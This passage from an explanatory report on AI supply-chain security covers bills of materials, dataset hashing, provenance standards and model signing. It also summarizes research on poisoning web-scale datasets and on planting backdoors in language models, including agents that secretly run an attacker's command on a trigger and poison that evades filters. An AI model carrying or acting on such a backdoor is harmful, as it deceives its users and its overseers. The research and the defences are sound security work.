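The document also goes out of date. If Larkfield retrains the assistant and sends only the new weights, the old hash will no longer match and the old list of datasets may be wrong. CISA expects a new SBOM with every new version of a product.

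### Generating the document from model cards

Writing bills of materials by hand for hundreds of models would take too long, so companies use software to generate them. How many fields the software can fill in depends on its source of information. Rajbahadur and colleagues report that at one multinational software company, information from hubs and websites could fill 40% of the fields for models made by others.

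Many bill-of-materials generators start from the model card, the page on which a publisher describes a model. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025) examined 1,247,149 cards on Hugging Face and found a median length of 238 words. Cards have little common structure, and some models have no card. A generator can copy the tags that publishers fill in on Hugging Face, but it has to search free text for the rest.

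The largest test so far shows how incomplete generated AI bills of materials can be. In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) started with 2.9 million models and ran OWASP's generator on the 97,940 that had more than 100 downloads. The tool's completeness scores for its own output averaged 54.31 out of 100, and no document scored above 68.7.

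The score makes the documents look better than they are. The tool divides the fields into five categories, multiplies the share of fields present in each by a fixed number of points, and then deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Points available | Average share present | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
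| Basic facts about the model | 20 | 81.75% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 19.51% | 5.9 |
| Links to other sources | 10 | 68.02% | 6.8 |

These add up to 57.0, and a 5% deduction brings the total to 54.2, close to the reported average. Every document earns the first 20 points for fields such as the format's name and the file's serial number, which give the customer no information about the model. The model card category, which should cover the training data and limitations, earns less than six points out of 30.

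Erfan and colleagues found a licence in 73% of the documents, datasets in 39%, technical limitations in 17% and a safety assessment in 10%. Nearly every document had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained anything beyond placeholder text. The study checked only whether a field had content, so some of the datasets listed may be wrong.

The generator probably caused part of the shortfall. Seven fields, including intended use and evaluation metrics, were empty in every document. Publishers commonly describe a model's intended use in its card, and it is hard to believe that none of the nearly 98,000 cards did so. Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's extraction method may have affected which fields appeared. A company that gets an empty field from this generator should read the model card before concluding that the publisher disclosed nothing.

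Publishers' own tags show that much of the information really is missing. *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* (2026) counted the tags on 1,922,385 Hugging Face models. Only 7.1% of the models had a tag naming a training dataset, and 29.6% had one naming a base model. The dataset figure is far below the 39% that Erfan and colleagues found, probably because Erfan and colleagues left out models that few people download. A model trained from scratch has no base model to name, but every trained model had training data, so a missing dataset tag is an omission.

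Researchers have tried to fill such gaps by inference. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) traced lineage patterns for 35,092 models from publishers' declarations, and for 141,654 after a program inferred the missing fields. Seven apparent patterns turned out to be fragments of longer chains. Inferred lineage is useful for studying the whole hub and for deciding which models to investigate. In a bill of materials, a supplier should label it as a guess, or a customer may rely on a parent model that nobody confirmed.

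### Generating it from code or an observed build

A company that trained its own model can use better sources than a model card. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that reads a project's code and MLflow logs and uses a language model to write the entries in SPDX format. Its developers tried it on eight open-source projects and graded the 124 fields it produced. They rated 59% perfect and 32% good, meaning only minor details were missing. The remaining 9% or so had substantial gaps or factual errors.

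This is promising for a small language model that runs on a company's own machines, but eight projects graded by the tool's developers are weak evidence. The errors also matter more than their number suggests, because a reader who would ask about an empty field probably won't question a fluent but false description of a dataset. Larkfield could use a language model for the descriptions but copy hashes, versions and dataset names directly from the logs.

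Tools that read files by fixed rules avoid inventing text. One such tool, Pitloom, introduced in October in SPDX's *News & Announcements* (2026), extracts information from Python build files and common model formats. Such tools can still produce different lists of what a project contains. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) describes a study that ran four ordinary SBOM generators on 7,876 software projects and found that their dependency lists were inconsistent. One generator listed an average of 13.7% of the libraries in Python projects more than once.

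The most direct source of information for a bill of materials is the build. Some systems, such as *AIBoMGen* (2026), produce a signed bill of materials during training from what they record.

Radanliev, Santos and colleagues tested automatic recording of this kind in *Operationalising artificial intelligence bills of materials for verifiable AI provenance* (2026). They recorded the software environments in which analyses ran, rebuilt those environments at four secure research sites and compared the hashes of the software components. They report "98.7% reproducibility fidelity across replicated executions". Although they had also planned to compare the outputs of the analyses, this figure refers only to the rebuilt software. It does not show that somebody could retrain a model from its bill of materials and get nearly the same weights.

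Even for software, the figure is hard to interpret. Radanliev and colleagues don't give the number of components behind the percentage. They obtained bit-for-bit identical environments at three of the four sites. In one passage they attribute the differences to operating-system libraries that changed version and were missing from the original record, and in another they say differences occurred only where a site blocked access to a service for looking up hashes. The first would be a gap in the bill of materials and the second a network restriction, which need different remedies. The experiment suggests that a detailed record can let another team reinstall almost the same software, but it provides no evidence about whether the entries for datasets or parent models are accurate.

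### Legal duties to document

No law requires the 50 G7 elements themselves, but several require similar information. The closest is the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk AI systems to prepare technical documentation and give information to the organisations that use them. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a law firm's analysis, identifies Articles 11 and 13 and Annex IV as the provisions that overlap with the G7 list. A customer chat assistant wouldn't normally count as high-risk, but a model Larkfield used to price life insurance would.

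The Act as adopted in 2024 set these duties to start on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk uses and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. In June 2026 Morgan Lewis still described the duties as binding "once in effect". Many guides still give the 2024 dates, so a supplier should take its deadline from the current consolidated text of the Act.

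Since 2 August 2025, providers of general-purpose models have had separate duties, which include giving documentation to companies that build on their models. Larkfield would want this documentation from the publisher of its base model. The Act exempts most models released under free and open-source licences from this requirement, though their publishers must still release a summary of the training content. Larkfield may therefore get less information about a model it downloads for free than about one it pays for.

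The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers software more generally. It requires manufacturers of products with digital elements to include an SBOM in their technical documentation, and its main duties apply from 11 December 2027. The Act doesn't require manufacturers to publish the SBOM, so a customer such as Ashby may still need to ask for one in its contract.

US requirements vary by sector. Since March 2023, companies seeking approval for internet-connected medical devices have had to give the Food and Drug Administration a software bill of materials (SBOM), and the agency may refuse an application if the SBOM is deficient. The Commerce Department first proposed that connected-vehicle companies submit a bill of materials every year. After objections that the information was sensitive, it instead required companies to keep evidence of their supply-chain checks, which can include a bill of materials,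 and produce it on request. In January 2026, the White House budget office withdrew its government-wide requirement for security attestations from federal software suppliers and left each agency to judge the risk of the software it buys.

### The objection that suppliers describe themselves

A sceptic could object that in all these documents suppliers are vouching for themselves. Larkfield could list a clean dataset and train on another, or omit a parent model whose licence it had broken, and the file would still pass every format check. CISA's rules do not cover checks of accuracy or completeness, and a signature would show only that Larkfield made the claims.

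This objection is largely right when the supplier is dishonest. But a supplier can also be a victim, as Larkfield was when somebody rewrote the web pages it collected. A supplier in that position has good reason to tell its customers the truth, and a bill of materials lets them act on the warning within minutes. A structured list also makes some honest mistakes visible. For example, Ashby might notice that the pedigree names a base-model revision that doesn't exist on the hub.

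The entries also differ in how easily a customer can check them. Ashby can recompute the hash of the file it received and look up the base model's licence. It can partly test the claim about the parent model if it has both sets of weights. Ashby has almost no way to confirm from the finished model that Larkfield used only the two datasets listed. It would need evidence recorded during training by a system that Larkfield's staff couldn't easily alter. CycloneDX has an optional "citations" section that attributes individual fields to whoever supplied them, so a customer can tell whether a build system recorded an entry or a manager typed it.

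A false entry also exposes the supplier to a legal claim that a blank one doesn't. If Larkfield signs a statement that it trained only on web-pages version 4 and letters version 2, and the contract makes that statement a condition of sale, Ashby has a claim against Larkfield if the statement turns out to be false. A vague entry would give Ashby a much weaker claim, so its contract should name the fields it needs: a hash that covers every file, the exact revision of each parent model, the version and hash of each dataset, and a reason for every "unknown".

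## Checking the origin and integrity of datasets

A bill of materials can give the hash of Larkfield's web pages, but the hash is only as useful as the data it was computed from. Getting the right data is harder with a dataset than with a model. A model's publisher releases a fixed set of files, and every customer downloads the same ones. Many large image datasets are lists of web addresses with captions, so each user has to fetch the images and may receive different ones from those the compiler saw. Other datasets are periodic copies of sites that people edit continually. Most datasets also mix material from so many sources that nobody could contact all the authors.

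LAION-5B, the dataset in which Stanford researchers found images of child abuse, is a list of links to several hundred terabytes of pictures. Publishers release lists like this because storing the pictures would be expensive and redistributing them could breach copyright or privacy law.

### Addresses that change owners

Suppose someone compiling an image dataset in 2021 lists the web address of a photograph on a hobbyist's site, with the caption "lighthouse". A year later the hobbyist stops paying for the domain name. A stranger buys it and can now serve any picture at the old address. A research team that downloads the dataset in 2023 receives the stranger's picture with the caption "lighthouse". The list hasn't changed, so checking its hash doesn't detect the substitution.

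Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, called this split-view poisoning and measured how much of ten image datasets a stranger could have taken over. They looked up every domain in May and August 2022, each time from two data centres, and counted a domain as expired if all four lookups failed. They then checked which expired domains were for sale and ranked them by images per dollar. The table gives some of their percentages as approximate numbers of images.

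| Dataset | Release | Images listed | On expired domains | Available to a buyer with $1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-2B-en | 2022 | 2.3 billion | 6.7 million (0.29%) | at least 230,000 (0.01%) |
| COYO-700M | 2022 | 747 million | 11.3 million (1.51%) | at least 750,000 (0.10%) |
| LAION-400M | 2021 | 408 million | 2.9 million (0.71%) | at least 200,000 (0.05%) |
| CC3M | 2018 | 3.3 million | 34,000 (1.04%) | at least 2,600 (0.08%) |
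| FaceScrub | 2014 | 100,000 | 4,500 (4.51%) | at least 600 (0.61%) |

For $60 a year, a buyer could have controlled 0.01% of the images in LAION-400M (about 41,000) or COYO-700M (about 75,000). Manipulating a model can take far fewer images. Carlini and colleagues replaced 1,000 images, or 0.00025% of the dataset, in their own copy of LAION-400M and trained an image-recognition model on it. In 60% of cases, the model gave the targeted picture the wrong label they had chosen.

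People were still downloading these old lists. The researchers bought six expired domains for each dataset, returned an error to every request and logged who sent it. They counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. Even a new list can be vulnerable. COYO-700M took nearly a year to compile, and on the day of its release a buyer with $1,000 could have controlled 0.1% of its images.

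Carlini and colleagues also searched two of the datasets for signs that anyone had already done this, and found none. The closest case was a domain whose new owner returned an advertisement for every image request.

### What stored hashes catch and what they discard

The compiler can fix this by hashing each image when adding it to the list and publishing the hash beside the address. The downloading program then hashes each file it receives and discards any that don't match. In the example, it would discard the stranger's picture. *AI Data Security* (2025), guidance written by the NSA, CISA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, New Zealand and the UK, recommends this scheme. It also advises compilers to download the data again from time to time and remove or flag whatever has changed.

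A hash can reveal that an image has changed only if it covers the image itself and the downloader checks it. LAION had published hashes for LAION-5B, but they covered only the text of the URL and caption, which stays the same when the image changes. FaceScrub and an older collection of faces, PubFig, had image hashes, but of the six most popular download scripts for each, only one checked them.

After Carlini and colleagues warned the maintainers, six datasets began to include SHA-256 hashes of their images, among them LAION-400M, LAION-2B-en and CC3M. The researchers also added a checking option to img2dataset, the program that made about three-quarters of the requests they had logged. When they revised the paper, three large datasets released after its first version, including Falcon RefinedWeb, still had no such hashes. A team that downloads a list should therefore check that it includes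 image hashes and that the downloader compares the images against them.

Strict hash checking discards a lot of good data. If a website recompresses or shrinks its images, their hashes change even though they look the same to a person. Carlini and colleagues had a copy of CC3M from 2018 and downloaded it again in 2023. Of 3.3 million images, 2.9 million were still online, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. The check would have discarded the other 1.8 million, most of which were probably harmless.

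Checking images with perceptual hashes, which are similar for images that look similar, would keep more of this data. COYO-700M includes these hashes. They help identify accidental changes, but they don't protect against tampering, because an attacker can craft a harmful image whose perceptual hash matches the original's.

The date of a hash matters too. By April 2022, about five months after the release of LAION-400M, roughly 175 million of its 408 million images no longer closely matched what the compilers had seen. Hashes that a maintainer computes from a later download protect users against further changes, but images that had already changed will pass the check.

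Larkfield's collection is small enough that it can avoid most of these problems by using the snapshots described earlier, provided that Larkfield saves each web page when its staff review the page. If a website later changes hands, the new owner's text can't reach the training data until Larkfield collects the site again.

### Snapshots of pages that anyone can edit

Wikipedia avoids the problem of dead links by publishing complete copies of itself, but an attacker can exploit the timing. Wikipedia copies its English edition twice a month, working through the articles in a predictable order. Anyone who vandalises an article shortly before it is copied can get false text into the copy, where it stays even if a volunteer corrects the live page minutes later. Carlini and colleagues estimated from past edit records that an attacker could have poisoned 6.5% of English articles this way. Their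 estimates for other languages ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%. The researchers made no edits themselves and expected bans and limits on editing to keep real attackers well below these figures.

Hashes don't help here because every user receives the same poisoned copy, and its hash is correct. If Wikipedia instead held each copy for a day and applied the corrections trusted moderators made in that time, it would remove about 90% of vandalism, compared with 50% with a five-minute delay. Copying the articles in random order would also make it harder to predict when each one is copied.

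Neither approach works well for Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that supplies much of the text used to train language models. It has no moderators, and legitimate pages change so much between visits that a large change isn't suspicious.

### Records of where data came from

Users also need to know who wrote the data, how it was collected and on what terms they may use it. Published descriptions often get these facts wrong. *The Data Provenance Initiative* (Mahari, Chen and colleagues, 2023) audited 1,858 text datasets from 44 widely used fine-tuning collections. Annotators checked each dataset's paper, code repository and hub page for a licence that its creators had applied to the data rather than to the accompanying code.

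On GitHub and Hugging Face, 72% of the dataset licences were "unspecified". Annotators searched for the missing licences and reduced that share to 30%, so in many cases the datasets' creators had chosen a licence and it was lost when others repackaged the data. Of the Hugging Face licences analysed, 66% were in a different category of permitted use from the one the creators had stated, and Hugging Face's version was often more permissive.

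Licences are mainly a legal concern, but they are also a good test of provenance records in general, because an outsider can compare the label with what the author wrote. If repackaging so often loses a one-line licence, a detailed account of how somebody cleaned the data is unlikely to survive much better. The audit is limited in that it dates from 2023 and its annotators accepted the authors' word that they had the right to license the material.

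Standard fields could make such gaps easier to notice. In July 2024 the Data & Trust Alliance, a business consortium, published version 1.0.0 of its Data Provenance Standards. According to Cybersecurity Dive, nineteen members wrote it, including IBM, Mastercard and Walmart. Bobbit explains in *How Data Provenance Powers Trustworthy AI* that the Alliance had identified eight areas of metadata. Bobbit co-chairs the committee that now develops the standard at OASIS, an international standards body. According to OASIS's *Call for Participation*, the committee wants records that can describe a single column of a table. That would suit Larkfield's letters, where customers wrote one column and a labelling contractor filled in another.

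The committee's first draft is dated 7 May 2026, and OASIS asked for comments by 12 June in its *Invitation to comment on DPS TC's Data Provenance Metadata Version 1.0 CSD01* (2026). A separate international standard on data provenance, ISO/IEC 5181, was a final draft in July, according to DIN's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026). A program could use either one to reject a dataset whose licence field is blank. But suppliers fill in the fields, so the objection to bills of materials applies here too.

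C2PA, a coalition of technology and media companies, offers a way to sign such records. Its Content Credentials, originally for photographs and videos, are signed statements about a file's origin and edits. C2PA's *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* extends them to training data. A credential for a single-file dataset contains the file's hash. For a dataset of many files, it contains a list of the files' addresses and hashes, much like a signed manifest. A credential can't be embedded in the text or binary files that make up most datasets, so the publisher puts it in a separate file.

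C2PA suggests separate credentials for the parts of a dataset used for training, testing and evaluation. Larkfield could then compare the lists to see whether any file appears in both the training and the test data. A model's credential can list datasets as "ingredients", and a fine-tuned model's credential should also list its base model. Larkfield shouldn't copy the guidance's examples exactly, because one uses SHA-1 to hash a file, and in 2017 researchers produced two different files with the same SHA-1 hash.

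The guidance presents credentials as a protection against data poisoning, but like other signatures they can't reveal poison that was there before signing.

### How few poisoned documents are enough

The false pages behind Larkfield's recall were already in the dataset when Larkfield hashed it. How much such pages matter depends on how much bad data a model can tolerate. Earlier research on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, assumed that an attacker controlled a fixed share of the data, such as 0.1%. If so, attacks would become less practical as datasets grew.

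Souly, Rando and colleagues, mainly at the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, tested this assumption in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025). They trained 72 models from scratch in four sizes, from 600 million to 13 billion parameters (weights), and gave larger models more text, as developers normally do. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into each training set. Each poisoned document contained ordinary text, then a trigger phrase, then gibberish. The documents were meant to create a backdoor that would make a model write gibberish whenever it saw the trigger and behave normally otherwise.

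They measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size, raising perplexity by more than 200. The largest model was trained on 260 billion tokens (words or parts of words), of which the 250 documents supplied 420,000, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required 0.1% of the tokens, an attacker would have had to plant about 155,000 documents of the same length.

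In fine-tuning, too, the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the data. The backdoor made Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-3.5 Turbo comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. For the Llama model, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference.

These results do not establish 250 poisoned documents as a general threshold. Producing gibberish is one of the simplest behaviours to plant, and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related experiment, further training on clean text gradually weakened a backdoor that switched the model's language from English to German.

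Later work supports the view that the number of poisoned examples matters, but finds higher thresholds for more complicated behaviour. *SilentCall* (2026), which studies models that secretly misuse the software tools they can operate, reports 161 fine-tuning runs on a four-billion-parameter model with different numbers of poisoned and clean examples. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when those examples made up 49% of the data. Attacks commonly succeeded with about 1,000 or more.

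Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, addressed part of the gap that Souly and colleagues had left. They poisoned only the pretraining text, then used clean data for every later stage as they turned the models into agents that run commands on a computer, and the backdoor survived. With 0.1% of the text poisoned, the largest model ran the attacker's command at least once in 32 attempts on 92.7% of prompts that contained the trigger, in this case an ordinary-looking file path. The smallest model did so on 13.1%. The poisoned and clean models scored almost the same on general ability tests, so routine evaluation would have missed the backdoor.

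That 0.1% came to about half a million documents. When Hu and colleagues used only 2,500, with a rarer kind of trigger, the attack's success rate fell to 1.4% of prompts in a single run. Souly and colleagues got a much stronger result with a tenth as many documents. The experiment doesn't settle whether the number of poisoned documents or their share of the training data matters for agents, because models of every size were trained on the same amount of text.

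Poisoned text must also get into the training data. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated the chance for comments left on other people's websites. They found comment sections on 3.4% of a sample of pages from Common Crawl. They then simulated adding comments and ran the pages through the steps that one open developer uses to prepare its data. Text extraction kept 71.9% of the comments, and 5.5% of the remaining pages passed the filters:

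0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055 ≈ 0.0013, or 0.13%

To get 250 poisoned pages into the dataset, an attacker would have to try about 190,000 pages. Most of those pages have no comments, so the attacker would need to post on only about 6,500. The estimate comes from one set of filters and a simulation, so other developers' data could be easier or harder to poison.

Graf and colleagues also found that training on clean data can nearly erase the effect of some poisoned data. They planted text that favoured one company over a rival, as 0.1% of the training data. This shifted their largest model's preferences by 19 percentage points before it was trained to follow instructions, but by only 2.6 points afterward. Their result may differ from Hu and colleagues' because the poisoned documents were written differently. Hu and colleagues' most effective documents stated a rule in ordinary prose. When they instead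 used example conversations, which are closer to Graf and colleagues' questions and answers, the success rate fell from 92.7% to 3.2%.

These findings undermine advice from NSA, CISA and FBI to add clean data to "outnumber" a small number of poisoned examples so that the model forgets them. Mixing in more clean data gave little or no protection in the experiments by Souly and colleagues and in *SilentCall*. *Homeopathic Learning* (2026) reports that diluting poisoned fine-tuning data can even strengthen its effect, at least in small open-weight models. Training on clean data after the poisoned stage is more promising, but Hu and colleagues' backdoor survived it.

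### How well filters work

A company can also try to remove poisoned examples before training. One can judge a filter simply by how many examples an attacker must plant to get past it. If an attack needs *n* examples to get through and the filter catches a share *r* of those planted, the attacker has to plant *n* / (1 − *r*). The table applies this formula to measured catch rates, with *n* set to 250.

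| Filter | Data tested | Poison caught | Clean data lost | Examples to plant for 250 to survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Exam questions | 2.8% | up to 5% | about 260 |
| Detect-CLIP-Backdoor-Samples | Images and text | 7.4% | – | about 270 |
| CLIPScore | Images and text | 36.5% | – | about 390 |
| VDC | Images and text | 46.9% | 23.0% | about 470 |
| TraceGuard | Images and text | 98.4% | 5.4% | about 15,600 |

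The last column is only an illustration, because the figure of 250 comes from text models and most of these filters were tested on images with captions. It does show that a mediocre filter achieves little, since one that catches nearly half the poisoned data less than doubles the attacker's work.

*Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports results for a perplexity filter, which removes text that a language model predicts poorly, on the theory that poisoned text reads oddly. But the poisoned examples were more predictable than the clean ones. In a collection of tweets, the median perplexity was 59 for poisoned examples and 233 for clean ones, and the filter caught none of the poison. Removing unusually predictable text would have worked better against this attack, but an attacker who expected that could write less predictable text.

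*TraceGuard* (2026) reports the other figures, which are averages over 19 poisoned datasets. The paper introduces a filter, also called TraceGuard, that looks for unusual relationships between examples across the whole collection. The filter caught at least 90% of the poison in every dataset, which is impressive, but its developers ran the comparison themselves.

Even a filter this good would produce many false alarms. If it performed at its average rates on a million image-caption pairs, 1,000 of them poisoned, it would remove about 54,000 clean pairs along with 984 poisoned ones, and leave 16 poisoned pairs in the dataset. A developer with plenty of data could accept losing the clean pairs, but staff who inspected the rejected pairs would find fewer than two poisoned ones in every hundred.

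Ordinary quality filters aren't a substitute for checking a dataset's origin and integrity. In Graf and colleagues' simulation, 5.5% of pages with planted comments passed the filters, compared with 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The filters rejected most pages of both kinds, and the planted comments made little difference to whether a page passed.

Some poisoned data may have no feature that a filter could recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) adapted subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to that trait. Their attack survived 11 data-level defences, including one in which another model paraphrased every example. They report that a defender couldn't filter out the poisoned data even knowing exactly how it was made, and they recommend auditing the finished model as well.

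### Choosing and protecting sources

Because filters miss so much, the data's origin matters. The NSA, CISA and FBI advise organisations to use authoritative sources where possible. They describe filtering as "a best-effort endeavor" and recommend against web-crawled data for organisations that lack the resources to check it. They suggest that developers who do use such data trust an image and caption only if the pair appears on many different websites, so that an attacker would have to take over many sites.

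Graf and colleagues propose more selective measures. Developers could remove comments before processing a page, give less weight to pages where anyone can post without an account, or compare two visits to the same page and flag text that visitors have added. Removing comments seems well worth doing, since it would close the route they studied and affect only 3.4% of pages. Unlike filters, however, these proposals have no measured catch rates.

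Larkfield has an easier task than the developer of a large model. It can choose the sites of a few hundred insurers, regulators and consumer organisations, and have an employee check who runs each one. It could also limit the number of pages it takes from any one site, making a single compromised site less likely to supply the 1,000 or so examples that mattered in *SilentCall*. An attacker with several sites could get around the limit, and simpler behaviours may need fewer examples.

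Under the guidance, an organisation should also sign a dataset when it receives it, and each person who changes the data should sign the new version. The organisation should check the database's certificate before every training run. If the check fails, it should stop the run and audit the whole database. This would catch a Larkfield employee who altered approved letters without authority, but not one with permission to sign the change.

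NSA, CISA and FBI suggest that suppliers of outside data and models formally certify that these contain no known compromised data. Because the certificate covers only known problems, a supplier that had never looked for poisoned data could sign it honestly. Larkfield should ask which filters the supplier used and what share of planted test examples they caught. The agencies say suppliers should ideally provide such evidence.

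Their advice on spotting poisoning in a running system is less reliable. They associate slow changes in performance with ordinary shifts in the data, and sudden ones with an attack. A backdoor like the one Hu and colleagues planted would not change performance until somebody used the trigger.

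## Signing models and verifying the signatures

Even when a publisher has checked its training data carefully, users need to know that the finished model files they receive are the ones it released. A signature can show this if it covers every file the model needs. In June 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group, published OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), a standard for such signatures. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens et al., 2025) describes it as suitable for models of any format and size.

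### From files to a signature

Suppose that Example Lab, the fictional publisher of Larkfield's base model, signs a release with the project's free tool, model-signing. The tool hashes every file and lists the results in a manifest, shown here with shortened hashes:

```
chat_template.jinja         a91c...
config.json                 07fe...
model-1-of-2.safetensors    3d52...
model-2-of-2.safetensors    c6b8...
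tokenizer.json              f410...
```

The tool places the manifest in a statement in the in-toto format, which many programs already use for signed claims about software. It signs the statement and puts the statement and signature in one envelope, so that nobody has to keep two files matched up. It then adds a layer around the envelope with whatever a user will need to check the signature, such as a public key. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* (2025) describes these layers in detail. The result is a single file, called model.sig by default, which Example Lab uploads beside the model. Signing doesn't change the model's own files, including the two .safetensors files that hold the weights.

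Signing each file separately would be weaker than signing a model's files together because, as Red Hat points out, people could mix signed files from different releases. For example, an intruder could pair new weights with an old chat template, and every signature would still pass verification.

*Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), guidance from CoSAI, an industry coalition on AI security, notes that a manifest also lets a computer hash many files at once and lets users check only the files they need. A publisher can compute one root hash from the manifest to identify the model in other documents, such as a bill of materials.

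When Larkfield downloads the base model, its engineers verify it with the same tool. The tool first checks the signature on the statement. It then hashes the files on Larkfield's disk and compares the hashes with the signed manifest (Sigstore, *model-signing 1.1.1*, 2025). Sigstore is the open-source project that maintains the tool and also runs a public signing service.

### What verification reports

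The table shows what Larkfield's engineers would see in five cases, using the tool's default settings and a signature that covers the whole release.

| Situation | Result | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing has changed | Success | The signature is valid and every hash matches |
| One byte of the weights has changed | Failure | The hash of that file differs from the manifest |
| Someone has swapped the chat template | Failure | The hash of the template differs from the manifest |
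| Someone has added a file | Failure | The manifest has no entry for it |
| Nothing has changed, but Larkfield expects the wrong signer | Failure | The signature belongs to a different identity |

If a file has changed, the manifest's signature is still valid but the hash comparison fails. An intruder could edit the manifest to match the altered file, but then the signature check would fail. Red Hat demonstrated a simple case by signing an IBM model and deleting its configuration file. Verifying the model again produced the error "Signature mismatch". Since version 1.1.0, the error has included details of the mismatch. The error can't show whether the cause was an attack, a failing disk or an interrupted download.

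Two settings can make verification succeed when it should fail. The first lets a publisher exclude files from the manifest, and the example in Sigstore's *model_signing* documentation excludes the README. The tool records the exclusions in the signature and skips those files during verification. This is reasonable for a README, but if Example Lab excluded the chat template, Larkfield could verify a release with a swapped template and see no error. The second setting lets the user ignore files that aren't in the manifest, which is convenient for a folder where engineers keep notes. But some software loads any file that has the right name, so an intruder could add such a file without causing verification to fail. Larkfield should leave the second setting off and read the list of exclusions before it accepts a publisher's signature.

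The checking tool can itself have bugs. According to Sigstore's *Releases*, version 1.0.1 fixed a bug in which the command-line tool could report that verification had passed when it had failed. The tool also returned the exit code for success, so an automated pipeline would have accepted an altered model. Larkfield can catch such bugs by regularly giving its pipeline a deliberately altered model and confirming that the pipeline rejects it.

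The case of a wrong signer needs more care than the others. If an engineer mistypes Example Lab's identity, the tool rejects a genuine model, which is annoying but harmless. The dangerous mistake is to verify a model against an attacker's identity. For example, a stranger could post an altered copy of the model under the name "Examp1e Lab", sign it, and list his own address on the page as the official signer. If an engineer copies that address into the command, the altered model will pass verification. Larkfield should get the expected identity from Example Lab's own website or contract, record it once, and use that record for every later release.

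Even careful publishers can make signature verification harder than necessary. IBM's *Signature verification*, which explains how to check the company's Granite models, gives the signer's email address in lower case in the text but with capitals in the command. A program that compares addresses exactly would accept only one of them.

### Keys, certificates and login identities

OMS supports several signing methods, which differ in what the publisher must protect and how users identify the signer. A certificate here is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a named party.

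| Method | What the publisher protects | How users identify the signer | Public record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Held key | A private key, in a file or a hardware device | They obtain the public key from the publisher | None |
| Held key with a certificate | The same | An authority they trust vouches for the key | None |
| Sigstore | A login account | A short-lived certificate names the account | Transparency log |

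Signing with long-lived private keys suits a company that already manages keys for its software, or whose computers have no internet connection. The publisher has to keep each key secret for years, replace it if it leaks, and tell every user about the replacement.

Sigstore removes most of this work by giving each signature its own key. When Example Lab's engineer signs a release, the tool creates a new key pair and asks the engineer to log in through a provider such as Google, GitHub or Microsoft. Sigstore's certificate authority checks the login and issues a certificate that links the public key to the engineer's account. The tool then signs the manifest with the private key, which is not needed again, and records the signature in the transparency log.

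The certificate lasts only long enough to sign one model, according to Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*. Users can still verify the signature years later, because the recorded time shows that the certificate was valid when the engineer signed. They must specify both the account and the login provider they expect, since a different provider might vouch for the same email address.

An automated job can also have an identity. On GitHub's build service, for example, the identity includes the project, the file that defines the job and the code branch it came from. Larkfield could require a signature from Example Lab's official release job and reject one from an individual employee. The attack on TanStack shows the limit of this rule, because the intruders got their code into the genuine release process.

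People who use Sigstore for ordinary software seem to like it. In interviews for *Why Johnny Adopts Identity-Based Software Signing* (2025), they mentioned ease of use more often than any other advantage. One participant said that with PGP, an older signing system, "you still have to figure out the key distribution problem". But the interviewees had already chosen Sigstore, and they also reported difficulties with it.

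### What the transparency log adds

Sigstore's public log is modelled on Certificate Transparency, which publishes every website certificate in append-only logs, where a website's owner can spot one that should not exist. The industry created Certificate Transparency after hackers broke into DigiNotar, a company that issued such certificates, in 2011. Meiklejohn and colleagues argue for treating models the same way, though they acknowledge that the log detects misuse and does not prevent it.

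Suppose a stranger takes over an Example Lab engineer's account and signs an altered model. Larkfield's check succeeds because the signature comes from the expected account. But the check also requires proof that the signature is in the log, so the stranger can't keep the signature secret. An Example Lab employee who looks at the log will find a release that nobody at the company made, and can warn users. A dishonest insider who signs a model in the company's name also leaves a record in the log.

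The log also makes it hard to target one customer. If the hub gave Larkfield an altered model with a misused signature and gave everyone else the real one, that signature would still have to appear in the public log.

This depends on someone monitoring the log. Sigstore advises publishers to look for unexpected uses of their identity and was still developing a monitoring program in October 2025. If Example Lab never checks the log, it will be useful only for investigating incidents that someone has noticed by other means.

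Public logging also reveals who signed and when, along with a hash of what they signed. A company that wants to keep this private can run its own copy of Sigstore, which the model-signing tool has supported since version 1.1.0. Outsiders then can't check the log for misuse.

Meiklejohn and colleagues considered other systems before choosing Sigstore. Sigsum has a public log but leaves publishers to manage their own keys. The Notary Project, used mainly for packaged server software, needs managed keys and has no public log. SCITT offers both login identities and a log, but in 2025 it was still at an early stage and its developers did not consider it ready for production.

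### When to sign and when to check

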